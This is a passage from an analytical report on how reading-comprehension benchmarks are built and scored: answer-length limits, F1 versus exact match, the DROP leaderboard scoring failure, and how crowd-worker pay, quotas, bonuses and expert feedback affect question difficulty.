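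Requiring answers to be copied from the text probably excludes more questions than a word limit does. In NarrativeQA, only 44% of the answers appear word for word in the plot summary the writer read, and only 30% appear in the full story. Slight rewording would have made some of the other answers match the text, but probably not all.

Annotators who are free to write longer answers don't necessarily ask about reasons, though. Fewer than 10% of NarrativeQA's questions begin with "why", while more than 60% begin with "what" or "who". Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, attribute NarrativeQA's short answers to its use of summaries. In their own multiple-choice benchmark, 24.6% of the questions are "why" questions, and the options average 11.2 words. But their writers mostly had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read the whole text and earned bonuses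 for hard questions, so these differences may explain the longer answers.

A limit on answer length can make a benchmark easier for models if it favours names and dates. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported SQuAD scores by type of answer. Their classifier scored 72.1 F1 on dates (people scored 93.9), 56.2 on people's names (95.4) and 34.3 on clauses such as "to avoid trivialization" (84.5). The gap between people and the classifier was about 22 points on dates, which offer few candidate answers, and 50 on clauses. The classifier is from 2016, and newer models will show smaller differences, but more than half of SQuAD's answers are dates, numbers or names.

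Short answers can still be hard to find, because the reader may have to calculate them in several steps. In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) limited answers to spans, dates and numbers, and two thirds of the answers were numbers. The best existing model they tested, a version of BERT, scored 32.7 F1, while people scored 96.4. BERT could only copy spans from the passage, and 45% of the training questions had no answer it could copy. It scored 70.1 on questions answered by a single span and 14.8 on those answered by a number. A model that Dua and colleagues built to count, add and subtract scored 44.2 on the number questions.

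DROP's answer rules also influenced the wording of its questions. To simplify scoring, the rules let workers give a number as the answer only if the question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?" This rule probably accounts for some of the "How many" questions that Parmar and colleagues traced to the sample questions.

### The cost of extra words

Suppose the gold answer has n words and a system returns all of them plus k extra words. Recall is 1, precision is n/(n + k), and the formula for F1 simplifies to:

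F1 = 2n / (2n + k)

| Words in gold answer | F1 with one extra word | F1 with six extra words | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0 |

Adding one extra word to a correct answer lowers F1 by 20 points if the gold answer has two words and by about 5 if it has ten. Exact match is 0 in both cases. But people are less likely to choose exactly the same ten words than the same two, so longer answers should lower exact match more than F1.

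In published scores, the gap between exact match and F1 is wider on datasets with longer answers. On DROP, where many answers are one word, people scored 94.1 on exact match and 96.4 on F1, a gap of about 2 points. Their gap on SQuAD was about 10 points. BERT's gap was 3 points on DROP and 27 on PolicyQA, where answers average 13.5 words. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ and DROP uses a stricter F1, which gives no credit when the numbers don't match. For example, "15 yards" scores 0 against "12 yards" instead of 0.50. Answer length also complicates comparisons between ordinary and adversarially collected questions, since the adversarial ones tend to have longer answers.

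*PolicyQA* (Ahmad, Tian and colleagues, 2020) reported BERT's scores on nine topics within one benchmark. On questions about sharing data with other companies, where answers averaged 9.3 words, BERT scored 35.0 on exact match and 60.2 on F1. On questions about international users and specific groups, such as children, answers averaged 52.8 words and the scores were 5.3 and 43.1, about 30 and 17 points lower. The topics in between don't follow a steady trend. BERT's F1 scores were similar on user choice (53.2) and data security (54.3), though answers averaged 11.0 words on the first and 34.6 on the second, so the topic evidently matters as well as the length.

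When writers use their own words, even a correct answer may share few words with the gold answer. NarrativeQA's scores include ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, with gaps allowed. People scored only 57.0, but this doesn't mean that they misunderstood 43% of the questions. Kočiský and colleagues say that humans solve the task easily. A program that used the gold answer to pick the most similar span in the summary scored 59.9. The program had an advantage because it could match either of two gold answers, while each human answer was compared with only one.

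Longer gold answers can be reworded in more ways, so correct paraphrases are more likely to get a low F1 score. *KPQA* (2020), which proposes a different way to score free-text answers, argues that NarrativeQA's answers are too short to represent this problem. An extra word lowers F1 less when the gold answer is long, but a paraphrase may lower it just as much or more.

### Long and short answers to the same question

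None of these benchmarks isolated the effect of a length limit, which would require giving similar writers the same passages and changing only the permitted length. Natural Questions comes closest, since its annotators marked a long and a short answer to the same question.

In *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), each annotator saw a search query and a Wikipedia page. The annotator first selected a long answer, usually a paragraph or table that contained all the necessary information, and then marked a short answer within it, which could be one or more names or other entities, or yes or no. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions and a short one for 36%.

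| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of a single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| F1 of the best model for each task | 54.8 | 35.7 |
| Share of sampled answers that experts judged correct | 90% | 84% |
| Share of annotations that matched the most popular answer | 83% | 64% |

F1 here counts whole answers, so an answer that differs from every gold answer by one word gets no credit. People scored 16 points lower on short answers than on long ones, and models scored 19 points lower. The gap between them therefore grew by only about 3 points, which means people and models shared most of the extra difficulty.

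Much of the gap between short-answer and long-answer scores seems to come from disagreement about wording. Experts judged short answers correct almost as often as long ones, but annotators were much less likely to agree on which short answer to choose. For a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, 25 annotators gave 11 different answers, all of them correct. Six chose "to the lungs", four chose "the lungs", four chose "lungs", six chose a more precise phrase, and five found no adequate short answer.

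The two tasks differ in more than length. A long answer is one of a limited number of paragraphs, tables and lists on the page, while a short answer can begin and end at any word. Annotators and models also have to decide whether a short answer exists, but this decision explains little of the drop in scores. On questions that had both kinds of answer, one model still scored 68.0 on the long answers and 40.4 on the short ones.

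The widely used open-domain version of Natural Questions, in which a system has to search Wikipedia for the answer, limits answers to five tokens (words or punctuation marks). Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, kept only questions with short answers and discarded answers over this limit, because longer ones often resemble snippets of text rather than a standard answer such as "Zone Improvement Plan", which is what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for. The limit makes exact match, their chosen score, much fairer, but it also removes many questions that need an explanation. Of the 7,830 questions in the original development set, which they used for testing, 3,610 remained.

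The privacy benchmarks PrivacyQA and PolicyQA use similar texts but differ in too many ways to show the effect of answer length. For PrivacyQA, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (*Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, 2019) had crowd workers ask questions about mobile apps without seeing the privacy policies. Seven experts with legal training then marked every relevant sentence. BERT scored 39.8 F1 on PrivacyQA, where people scored 68.9, and 56.6 on PolicyQA, which has shorter answers.

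PolicyQA has shorter answers than PrivacyQA, but other differences may also make it seem easier. Its passages are about 100 words long, while a whole PrivacyQA policy is over 3,000. PrivacyQA is scored by sentence and PolicyQA by word. PolicyQA's two annotators could also see the answers when they wrote the questions, and the researchers reused 714 general questions for about 25,000 answers. *Privacy Policy Question Answering Assistant* (2021) used both datasets for training but only PrivacyQA for testing, because PolicyQA's questions were less varied and less like those of real users.

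### SearchQA's human test

Dunn and colleagues recruited 13 students from a master's programme in data science and split them randomly into two groups. The first group received only questions with one-word answers, while the second received a mixture of questions with answers of one to three words. Each student had up to 40 minutes to answer as many questions as possible by clicking on words in about 50 search-engine snippets per question.

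The first group answered 67.0% of its questions correctly and the second 42.9%. Dunn and colleagues concluded that questions become harder as answers get longer. The average student scores were 64.9% and 43.9%, with standard deviations of 8.2 and 10.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, even with such small groups.

Part of the difference between the groups comes from the scoring, because a student in the second group who found two words of a three-word answer got no credit. The second group's F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 57.6, and using it reduces the difference from 24 points to about 9.

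The longer answers can't easily account for all the rest. About 63% of SearchQA's test questions have one-word answers. If the second group saw the same proportion and did as well on them as the first group, these questions alone would have given it a score of 41.9%. Its overall score was 42.9%, so it would have got only about 3% of the longer answers right, which is hard to believe. The second group probably did worse on one-word answers too, perhaps because its members were unsure how many words to click or were weaker at the task. Dunn and colleagues suspect that fatigue and fragmentary snippets also lowered both groups' scores.

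A model fell further behind people when the test included longer answers. It got 41.3% of the one-word answers right, about 26 points below people. A version that could produce several words scored 22.8 F1 on the full test set, which mixed one-word and longer answers, and was about 35 points below people. But this version also had to predict when to stop adding words, so the results don't show how well it found the relevant information.

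### Option length in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions avoid these scoring problems, which is partly why Pang and colleagues chose the format for QuALITY. But the length of the options can give away the answer. Writers often add details to the correct option so that nobody can dispute it, and they may put less effort into the distractors.

Suppose the correct option is the longest one in 40% of a benchmark's four-option questions. A program that always picks the longest option would score 40% without reading anything, compared with 25% for random guessing. Researchers can run this program to measure how well length predicts the answer, and ask writers to make the options about the same length. The check is especially useful when a new protocol produces longer options, as expert feedback did for Nangia and colleagues.

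In QuALITY, the best model scored 43.3% with only the questions and options, and 55.4% when it also had excerpts from the text. So it could get 18 of its 30 points above chance without the passage. Pang and colleagues tested whether picking the option that shared the most words with the article would work, but this scored only 26.6%. The model may have used option length or judged which option was most plausible. In a question about a character's greatest fear, the correct option, "Being lost and alone", is the longest of the four, but in another question the correct option is shorter than two of its distractors, so single examples don't settle whether length explains the score.

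### Models that answer in full sentences

Early models for span benchmarks copied their answers from the passage, so they usually returned only a few words. A chatbot is more likely to reply in a sentence. If the gold answer is "seven" and the model writes "Alabama is divided into seven congressional districts", the answer is correct, but the six extra words lower its F1 to 0.25. A wrong date can score higher, as in the earlier example of "19 October 1521".

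Extra text caused a well-known failure in 2023, after Hugging Face had added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Most models scored below 10 F1. Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* traced the low scores to the scoring software, which ended an answer at the first full stop and so cut a decimal such as 12.25 down to 12. The five models examined in detail got no decimal answers right.

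Other answers were too long. Many models gave the correct answer, started a new line and continued with an invented passage until they reached a full stop. In the discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had correctly answered "10" and then begun a passage about a basketball team. The software also failed to recognise a number followed by a line break, so a correct "10" could score 0. In Hugging Face's example, the processed answer contained six words besides the number, so F1 would have been only 0.25 even if the software had recognised the number.

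These models added unrelated text rather than answering in full sentences, but F1 penalises both in the same way. Good models that wrote long answers scored lower than weaker ones. When Hugging Face cut the stored answers at the first line break, the DROP scores agreed much better with the models' results on other benchmarks. A full correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard. It later reported in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that a similar stopping rule had unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

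Researchers still use several scoring methods. Codesota, a website that collects benchmark results, lists F1 scores on DROP for models from 2025 and 2026. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, a textbook on training language models, says that models now commonly answer multiple-choice tests with just the letter of an option. It also describes how researchers began using language models to judge answers as questions became more open-ended.

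To score an answer, a judge model typically takes the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. It can mark the sentence about Alabama correct despite the extra words. Some papers also report an older score. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), for example, reports both ROUGE and a language model's ratings for NarrativeQA.

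A judge should remove most of the penalty for longer answers, which may partly explain why *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* found judge scoring closer to human judgment. But the score also depends on the judge and its instructions, not just the model being tested, so results from different judges may not be comparable. Judge scoring also can't change which questions writers could ask, so a benchmark limited to five-word answers will still contain few questions about reasons.

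## What do question quotas, time targets and pay do to the questions?

Besides limiting the answers, a protocol sets how many questions a writer must produce, how long the work should take and what it pays. If the pay per question is fixed, a worker's earnings depend on speed:

hourly pay = pay per question × 60 / minutes per question

At SQuAD's rate of 12 cents a question, a worker who spends 30 seconds on each question instead of 48 earns $14.40 an hour instead of $9, and one who spends 90 seconds earns $4.80. The fastest method is usually to take a question pattern that has worked before and apply it to the next easy fact. Unless someone checks for difficulty, a worker who takes the time to write harder questions earns less per hour.

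A quota could also make questions harder. A passage contains only so many obvious facts, and a worker who has used them all may have to write questions that combine sentences or require an inference. But a worker can often write several simple questions before that happens. One SQuAD paragraph, about oxygen, gives the element's symbol, atomic number, group in the periodic table, rank by abundance and share of the atmosphere, which is enough for five. Less obvious facts also aren't necessarily harder for a model to find, since it can match a question's words to the passage for minor details too.

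### Six protocols compared

The table covers five benchmarks and the baseline protocol of a 2021 trial, in which Nangia and colleagues compared four ways of collecting multiple-choice questions. The only new benchmark is *PQuAD* (Darvishi, Shahbodagh and colleagues, 2022), a Persian counterpart to SQuAD built from Wikipedia articles. A dash means the benchmark's paper gives no figure.

| Benchmark | Questions per writer | Time | Pay | Time per question | Pay per question |
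|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Up to 5 per paragraph | 4 minutes | $9 an hour | 48 seconds | $0.12 |
| PQuAD | 5 to 10 per paragraph | 15 minutes | – | 1.5 to 3 minutes | – |
| NewsQA | Up to 3 per article | – | – | – | – |
| DROP | At least 12 across 5 passages | Up to 30 minutes | $5 | 2.5 minutes | $0.42 |
| QuALITY | 10 per article | About 50 minutes | $12.50 plus bonuses | 5 minutes | $1.75 |
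| 2021 trial | 2 per passage | 12 to 15 minutes | $3.50 | 6 to 7.5 minutes | $1.75 |

The times aren't quite equivalent. SQuAD and PQuAD gave workers a target, the QuALITY figure is the median that writers reported, and the trial's figure is the researchers' estimate. All of them include reading time. A QuALITY article has about 5,000 words and punctuation marks and might take 20 minutes to read, which leaves about three minutes to write each question and its four options.

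A writer's quota also differs from the number of questions a passage gets. NewsQA has about nine questions per article, so at least three workers must have written about a typical article. Pang and colleagues gave each QuALITY article to two writers, who produced 20 questions between them. If writers can't see each other's work, each can start with the same obvious facts. Dua and colleagues gave DROP's workers some flexibility by setting a quota of 12 questions for each group of five passages, so a worker could write most of the questions about the easiest passages.

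More time and money don't seem to be enough to make questions hard. PQuAD's workers had two to four times as long per question as SQuAD's, yet the model XLM-RoBERTa scored 87.6 F1 on PQuAD, where people scored 88.3. The 2021 trial paid almost 15 times as much per question as SQuAD, but UnifiedQA came within about 3 points of people on the baseline questions. QuALITY paid the same average amount per question as the trial and had a 38-point gap between model and human scores, but its texts were also much longer and its writers more experienced.

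A small quota doesn't guarantee complex questions either. The NewsQA instructions told workers not to repeat similar questions, but also ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions because the answers would be too long. So the comparison between benchmarks can't separate the effect of the quota from those of the other rules.

### Question order and the size of the quota

No published trial appears to have varied only the quota, only the time or only the pay for writing reading-comprehension questions. The closest evidence compares the first and second questions workers wrote for each passage. Nangia and colleagues asked for two because they expected the second to be harder. Model accuracy was only 1.0 point lower on the second question when other crowd workers gave feedback, and 0.7 points lower when experts did. It didn't change in the baseline protocol, and it was 2.7 points higher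 on the second question when workers were asked to explain their questions.

With about 750 questions in each position, chance alone could easily produce differences of two points. A large effect of order is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one. It also provides little evidence about larger quotas, since most passages contain more than two easy facts.

The idea for the trial's two-question rule came from a study of natural language inference, a related task in which a system decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) hired 145 Chinese university students of language to write the second sentences, at about 4 cents a sentence. In one condition, the students wrote one sentence for each of the three labels. In another, they wrote three per label, and the instructions were otherwise the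 same.

The researchers also tried two stricter versions of the larger quota. One encouraged variety and offered a bonus for it, and the other allowed a negative word, such as "no", in only one of the three contradictions. They tested all four sets on models trained on other data:

| Condition | BERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per label | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Three sentences per label | 73.6 | 77.3 |
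| – first sentence only | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| – second sentence only | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| – third sentence only | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| Three per label, with encouragement and a bonus | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Three per label, with a limit on negative words | 65.8 | 70.8 |

Tripling the quota lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa, though with about 1,900 pairs tested in each condition, the difference for RoBERTa could be due to chance. The labels were no less reliable, since all five annotators agreed on 63.5% of the pairs with the larger quota and 62.1% with the smaller one.

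Nearly all of the drop was already there in the first of the three sentences, which also doesn't fit the idea that writers run out of easy material. If they did, the first sentence should be about as easy as a sentence written alone. Writers who knew they needed three sentences may have approached the task differently from the start, or the writers themselves may have differed between conditions.

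Tripling the quota also increased the reuse of patterns. The Chinese word for "no" occurred 912 times in the three-sentence set but only 750 times in the one-sentence set, which was nearly as large. Almost four fifths of its uses in each set were in contradictions. A model can use such a word to guess the label without reading the first sentence, so a larger quota can make some items harder while making others easier to guess.

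The extra rules made a bigger difference than the quota. Compared with the plain three-sentence condition, encouragement and a bonus lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points, and the limit on negative words lowered it by 6.5 to 8. With these rules, the third sentence was 3 to 5 points harder than the first. A quota may therefore work better when the instructions specify how the additional items should differ.

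In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on an even simpler task, rewording sentences. Each crowd worker took part in only one condition. Asking for two versions instead of one made no significant difference to how varied the wording was. Changing the sample sentences did, which agrees with Parmar and colleagues' findings about question writing. But going from one version to two is a small change, and the experiment measured how varied the wording was, not how difficult it was.

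### Repetition over weeks of work

Many workers complete hundreds of tasks for the same project, so fatigue might matter more than the quota for a single passage. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied about 830,000 questions and answers that crowd workers wrote about images over three months. Each task required seven questions on each of two images and took about four minutes, or 17 seconds per question. At $6 an hour, a worker earned about 3 cents per question.

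The researchers followed the 128 workers who completed at least 100 tasks. The median worker wrote about 3,000 questions. On average, other workers judged 88.4% of a worker's question-answer pairs correct at the start and 87.5% at the end. Variety fell somewhat more, with the share of distinct two-word sequences in each pair of consecutive tasks dropping from 60.7% to 54.0%. About 2% of workers ended up writing generic questions that would suit almost any image.

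This is fairly reassuring about accuracy, but the study didn't measure difficulty, and a correct question can still be very easy. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, so those who tired of the work may have left before completing 100 tasks.

Labelling tasks, where workers only choose a category, show some evidence of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The increase was consistent for only two annotators, but agreement fell most steeply in the batches with more long runs. Three people are too few to show how common this is, and writing questions may tire people differently.

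Workers may also repeat themselves because they aren't rewarded for variety. In one protocol of the 2021 trial, workers earned an extra 50 cents per pair of questions for explaining each question. In a sample of 100 explanations, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial. However, repeated wording doesn't always make a question easy. Generic questions such as "What is the main point of the passage?" made up 15% of the sample from the trial's hardest dataset, compared with 3% of the baseline sample. A worker can reuse such a question and still write new, difficult answer options.

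### When a few people write most of the questions

In Hata and colleagues' data, the most active fifth of workers completed 91% of the question-writing tasks. Such concentration is common in crowdsourcing, and researchers often increase it by keeping only their best workers. Dua and colleagues, for example, gradually reduced DROP's pool to people who did the task well. A model trained on such a benchmark can learn the habits of a few writers and then be tested on questions by the same writers.

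Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets whose writers they could identify: OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and MNLI (English inference). None of them consists of questions about passages. Each dataset's five most productive writers supplied about 70% of CommonsenseQA, 53% of OpenBookQA and 22% of MNLI.

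The researchers first added a code identifying the writer to every item and trained BERT with and without it. With the code, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA increase could be due to chance. BERT could also often identify an item's writer from the item alone. Its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the top five MNLI writers.

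Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on new writers. They chose groups of five less productive writers, removed their items from the training data, and compared BERT's score on those items with its score on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because each group wrote only about 45 to 130 questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher on MNLI.

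Some writers may ask harder questions. To check this, the researchers took each dataset's five most productive writers in turn and moved 10% to 30% of the writer's items from the test set to the training set, keeping the training set the same size. This should have made little difference if the items were inherently difficult, but accuracy relative to a random test set rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MNLI, which has far more items, spread more evenly among writers.

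Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. Pang and colleagues largely did this for QuALITY, which had only 22 writers. SQuAD and DROP divide their questions by article or passage, so the same worker's questions could appear in both training and test sets. This overlap may have made the two benchmarks look easier for models trained on them, though nobody has measured the effect for either one.

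### Bonuses for difficult questions

A bonus can offset the financial incentive to write easy questions. QuALITY's writers received $1.25 per question, plus $1.20 if the question was clear but most readers under time pressure got it wrong. About four in ten questions earned the bonus. At the writers' average pay of $21.05 an hour, $1.20 covers about three and a half minutes of extra work.

But writers can't be sure that extra work will earn the bonus. If the extra work raises their chance by 20 percentage points, for example, the expected gain is 24 cents, or about 40 seconds' pay. So even a generous bonus may not justify much more thought, unless feedback helps writers predict which questions will qualify.

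Bonuses also encourage workers to write questions that do well on whatever measure of difficulty the researchers use. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), another inference dataset, paid crowd workers a bonus when a particular model got their item wrong and other people confirmed that the label was right. Workers kept trying until the model failed or they reached a limit of five or ten attempts. This rewards finding that model's weaknesses, which other models may not share. The researchers raised the pay as it became harder to write items the models got wrong, which made up for at least some of the extra time. In the 2021 trial's training protocols, workers instead earned $5, $7 and $10 for qualifying after successive rounds, based on ratings of how clear, demanding and creative their questions were.

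All three projects combined bonuses with other measures, such as feedback or the removal of weaker writers, so they don't show what the bonuses did on their own. Jiang and colleagues tested a bonus separately. Workers who earned 5 cents for each sentence that nobody else had written produced about as much variety as workers who earned 5 cents for matching someone else and workers who got no bonus. The bonus was small, and workers couldn't see what others had written.

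Stricter standards may mainly affect which workers stay. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 crowd workers to different standards for checking image descriptions. Some needed 96% accuracy on hidden test items to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, and the standard had no significant effect on it. Among workers who faced the higher standard and could see their score, 200 of 267 stopped once they fell below 96%. Checking descriptions is easier than writing questions, but a bonus that is hard to earn could work the same way, by keeping the people who already write hard questions.

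## Do crowd workers write harder questions after training and expert feedback?

Bonuses give crowd workers a reason to write hard questions, but workers may not know what makes a question hard. Researchers can try to teach them with practice tasks and comments on their work. Nangia and colleagues tested this in a 2021 trial that randomly assigned crowd workers to four protocols. The trial provides much stronger evidence than a comparison between benchmarks, because all four groups used the same source of passages, basic instructions and validation.

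### The four protocols

Every group wrote two questions per passage, each with four answer options. The passages came from a collection of American English that includes letters, fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. Workers were instructed to avoid reusing the passage's wording in the options and to write distractors that would look right to a careless reader.

The baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also wrote one to three sentences explaining how to answer each question and what made it challenging. The researchers hoped this would lead workers to assess their own questions.

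The other two groups started with a tutorial. In two quizzes, workers compared pairs of questions and chose the one that was less ambiguous, more difficult or more creative, or that had better distractors. They then wrote four questions of their own. Three experts, all with research experience in language processing, graded these on four criteria:

- whether the question was answerable and unambiguous
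- how closely someone would need to read the passage, on a five-step scale from not at all to more than once
- how creative the question was, on a four-step scale
- whether it had distracting options

The top 60% of workers passed if their questions were clear and answerable. Three practice rounds followed, each producing 400 to 500 questions. After each round, the best 80% of workers moved on and received a bonus and a message. The message compared their difficulty and creativity scores with the average, gave the share of their questions that were ambiguous or had good distractors, and listed their best and worst questions.

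In the expert-feedback group, experts graded at least four questions per worker in every round, which took them about 30 minutes per worker. In the crowd-feedback group, experts graded only the first practice round. They then promoted the top 20% of workers to grade the second and third rounds, where each question received five grades.

Only the questions written after this training counted. Each protocol produced between 1,534 and 1,600 questions. Validation removed 5.1% of the expert-feedback questions and 4.2% of the baseline ones, so expert feedback didn't lead to many more plainly faulty questions.

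### How much harder the questions were

The researchers tested RoBERTa, which they had trained on RACE's exam questions, and UnifiedQA, which had been trained on 15 question-answering datasets. The table gives human–model gaps in percentage points. The ten-validator sample is the part of each dataset that ten people answered.

| | Baseline | Written explanations | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
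|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa accuracy, all questions | 88.8 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| UnifiedQA accuracy, all questions | 93.6 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| Human accuracy, ten-validator sample | 95.9 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa gap, ten-validator sample | 8.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| UnifiedQA gap, ten-validator sample | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa gap, high agreement | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
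| UnifiedQA gap, high agreement | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa gap, unanimous | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| UnifiedQA gap, unanimous | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Both models were least accurate on the expert-feedback questions. On questions with unanimous answers, the gap between human and model accuracy was about twice as large with expert feedback as at baseline. The four protocols also kept the same order by model accuracy when the researchers trained RoBERTa on other datasets. It scored 74.1% on the baseline questions and 56.8% on the expert-feedback questions after training on CosmosQA, and 80.5% and 52.4% after training on QuAIL.

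The UnifiedQA result on unanimous questions is less certain than the RoBERTa result. UnifiedQA got about 20 of 271 expert-feedback questions wrong, compared with 13 of 340 baseline questions. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty, or more often if a few writers supplied most of the hard questions. UnifiedQA still answered 92.5% of the unanimous expert-feedback questions correctly, so a 2026 model would probably get nearly all of them right. The trial shows that the protocol made questions harder than the baseline questions, but not that it made them hard by current standards.

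Written explanations had little effect on difficulty. They lowered model accuracy by about 2 points on the full set, and on unanimous questions the gap between human and RoBERTa accuracy was smaller than at baseline. Many workers copied their explanations, so they weren't assessing their questions. The explanations that weren't copied were usually specific, and some described why a distractor was tempting. Explanations might work better if researchers removed workers who copied them, but the trial didn't test this.

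### What changed in the questions

The partial-input tests suggest that expert feedback made the wording of the question matter more. With the question hidden, RoBERTa chose the right option for 69.9% of the baseline questions but only 52.0% of the expert-feedback ones. The other two groups were in between, at about 58%. With nothing hidden, a similarly trained model scored 87.9% at baseline and 82.8% with expert feedback, so hiding the question lowered accuracy by about 18 points at baseline and 31 with expert feedback.

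Expert feedback didn't make answers harder to guess without the passage, though. With the passage hidden, RoBERTa scored 41.9% on the baseline questions and 42.8% on those written with expert feedback. With only the answer options visible, it scored about 35% on both sets.

The options also became longer, averaging 9.1 words with expert feedback, 6.9 with crowd feedback, 4.1 with explanations and 3.7 at baseline. Workers usually copied one- and two-word options from the passage and more often paraphrased it in longer options. Correct options tended to be longer than distractors in all four groups. A program that used only option length to choose answers scored 34.3% with expert feedback and 34.2% at baseline, so the longer options didn't give away more answers.

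Workers who received feedback from experts or other workers also asked more "why" questions and fewer "who" and "when" questions. Nangia and colleagues nevertheless suspect that subtle answer options contributed more to the difficulty than complex questions did. This fits the relatively large share of generic questions in the expert-feedback set.

Item response theory, applied to 90 sets of model answers, gave a similar ranking, with the highest median difficulty for the expert-feedback questions and the lowest for the baseline questions. The crowd-feedback questions became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, right after the only round that experts graded.

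Questions from CosmosQA and QuAIL were considerably harder than those from any of the four protocols. Both benchmarks prescribe question types, so Nangia and colleagues suggest that mildly restricting what writers ask can make questions harder. That seems plausible, but the passages also differ, and some QuAIL questions may seem hard only because their gold answers are wrong.

### Harder or more ambiguous?

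Expert feedback looks more effective when only unanimous questions are counted. On the whole ten-validator sample, human accuracy was 3.1 points lower with expert feedback than at baseline and UnifiedQA's was 2.7 points lower, so the gap between them shrank slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0 points. RoBERTa's accuracy was 6.6 points lower, so its gap with humans grew, but human accuracy fell by almost half as much as RoBERTa's.

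Validators also agreed less about the expert-feedback questions than about the baseline ones. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the baseline questions and 0.67 for the expert-feedback questions. All the validators agreed on 71% of the baseline questions in the sample and 58% of the expert-feedback ones.

The published figures also make it possible to work out the scores on the disputed questions, those without a unanimous answer:

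| Disputed questions | Number | Human accuracy | UnifiedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 142 | 88% | 84% |
| Expert feedback | 193 | 84% | 86% |

UnifiedQA did slightly better than people on the disputed expert-feedback questions, which is why the overall gap between people and the model didn't grow. These questions may have been ambiguous, or clear but hard enough that validators made mistakes. The trial's results don't show which, so the finding that the gap doubled applies only to questions on which people agree.

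### Expert and crowd graders

Experts graded more consistently than the promoted crowd workers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 on the grading criteria compared with 0.33. If grades are this inconsistent, the wrong workers may advance to the next round, and writers may get conflicting feedback.

The two feedback protocols differed only in who graded the second and third rounds. Both used the same tutorial, expert grading in the first round, and the same pass rates and bonuses. Across all questions, the two protocols produced model accuracies within half a point of each other, both well below baseline. Expert grading had a clear advantage only on questions with high or unanimous agreement. Nangia and colleagues conclude that crowd grading isn't effective, but the protocol that included it still lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by 5.5 points. Most of that drop probably came from the steps the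 protocols shared.

Cost is a more convincing reason to prefer experts. With all the practice rounds included, questions written with expert feedback cost $3.76 each, or $4.23 with the experts' time, compared with $1.75 at baseline. Questions written with crowd feedback cost $5.00 each, because every practice question in two rounds needed five grades at 50 cents apiece.

Training is mostly a fixed cost, so the price per question falls as writers produce more:

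cost per question = $1.75 + training cost / number of questions

Training for the expert-feedback protocol costs about $3,900, including the experts' time. Spread over 10,000 questions instead of 1,580, that would add about 39 cents to each, for a total of $2.14 per question. But the same few people would have to write all 10,000, and a model trained on the benchmark could learn their habits, as Geva and colleagues found on other datasets.

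### Training or selection?

Only 20% of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round. The pass rates alone would have left 31% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so some workers probably also dropped out. The baseline protocol didn't remove its weaker writers this way.

Because the expert-feedback protocol also dropped weaker writers, it is hard to tell whether anyone learned to write better questions. Suppose UnifiedQA could answer 88% of the questions written by the best fifth of untrained workers. Picking those workers would then produce the same result as the protocol, even if the tutorial and messages had taught them nothing. To separate the two effects, a study would need one group that gets feedback and keeps all its writers, and a second that drops its weaker writers but gets no feedback.

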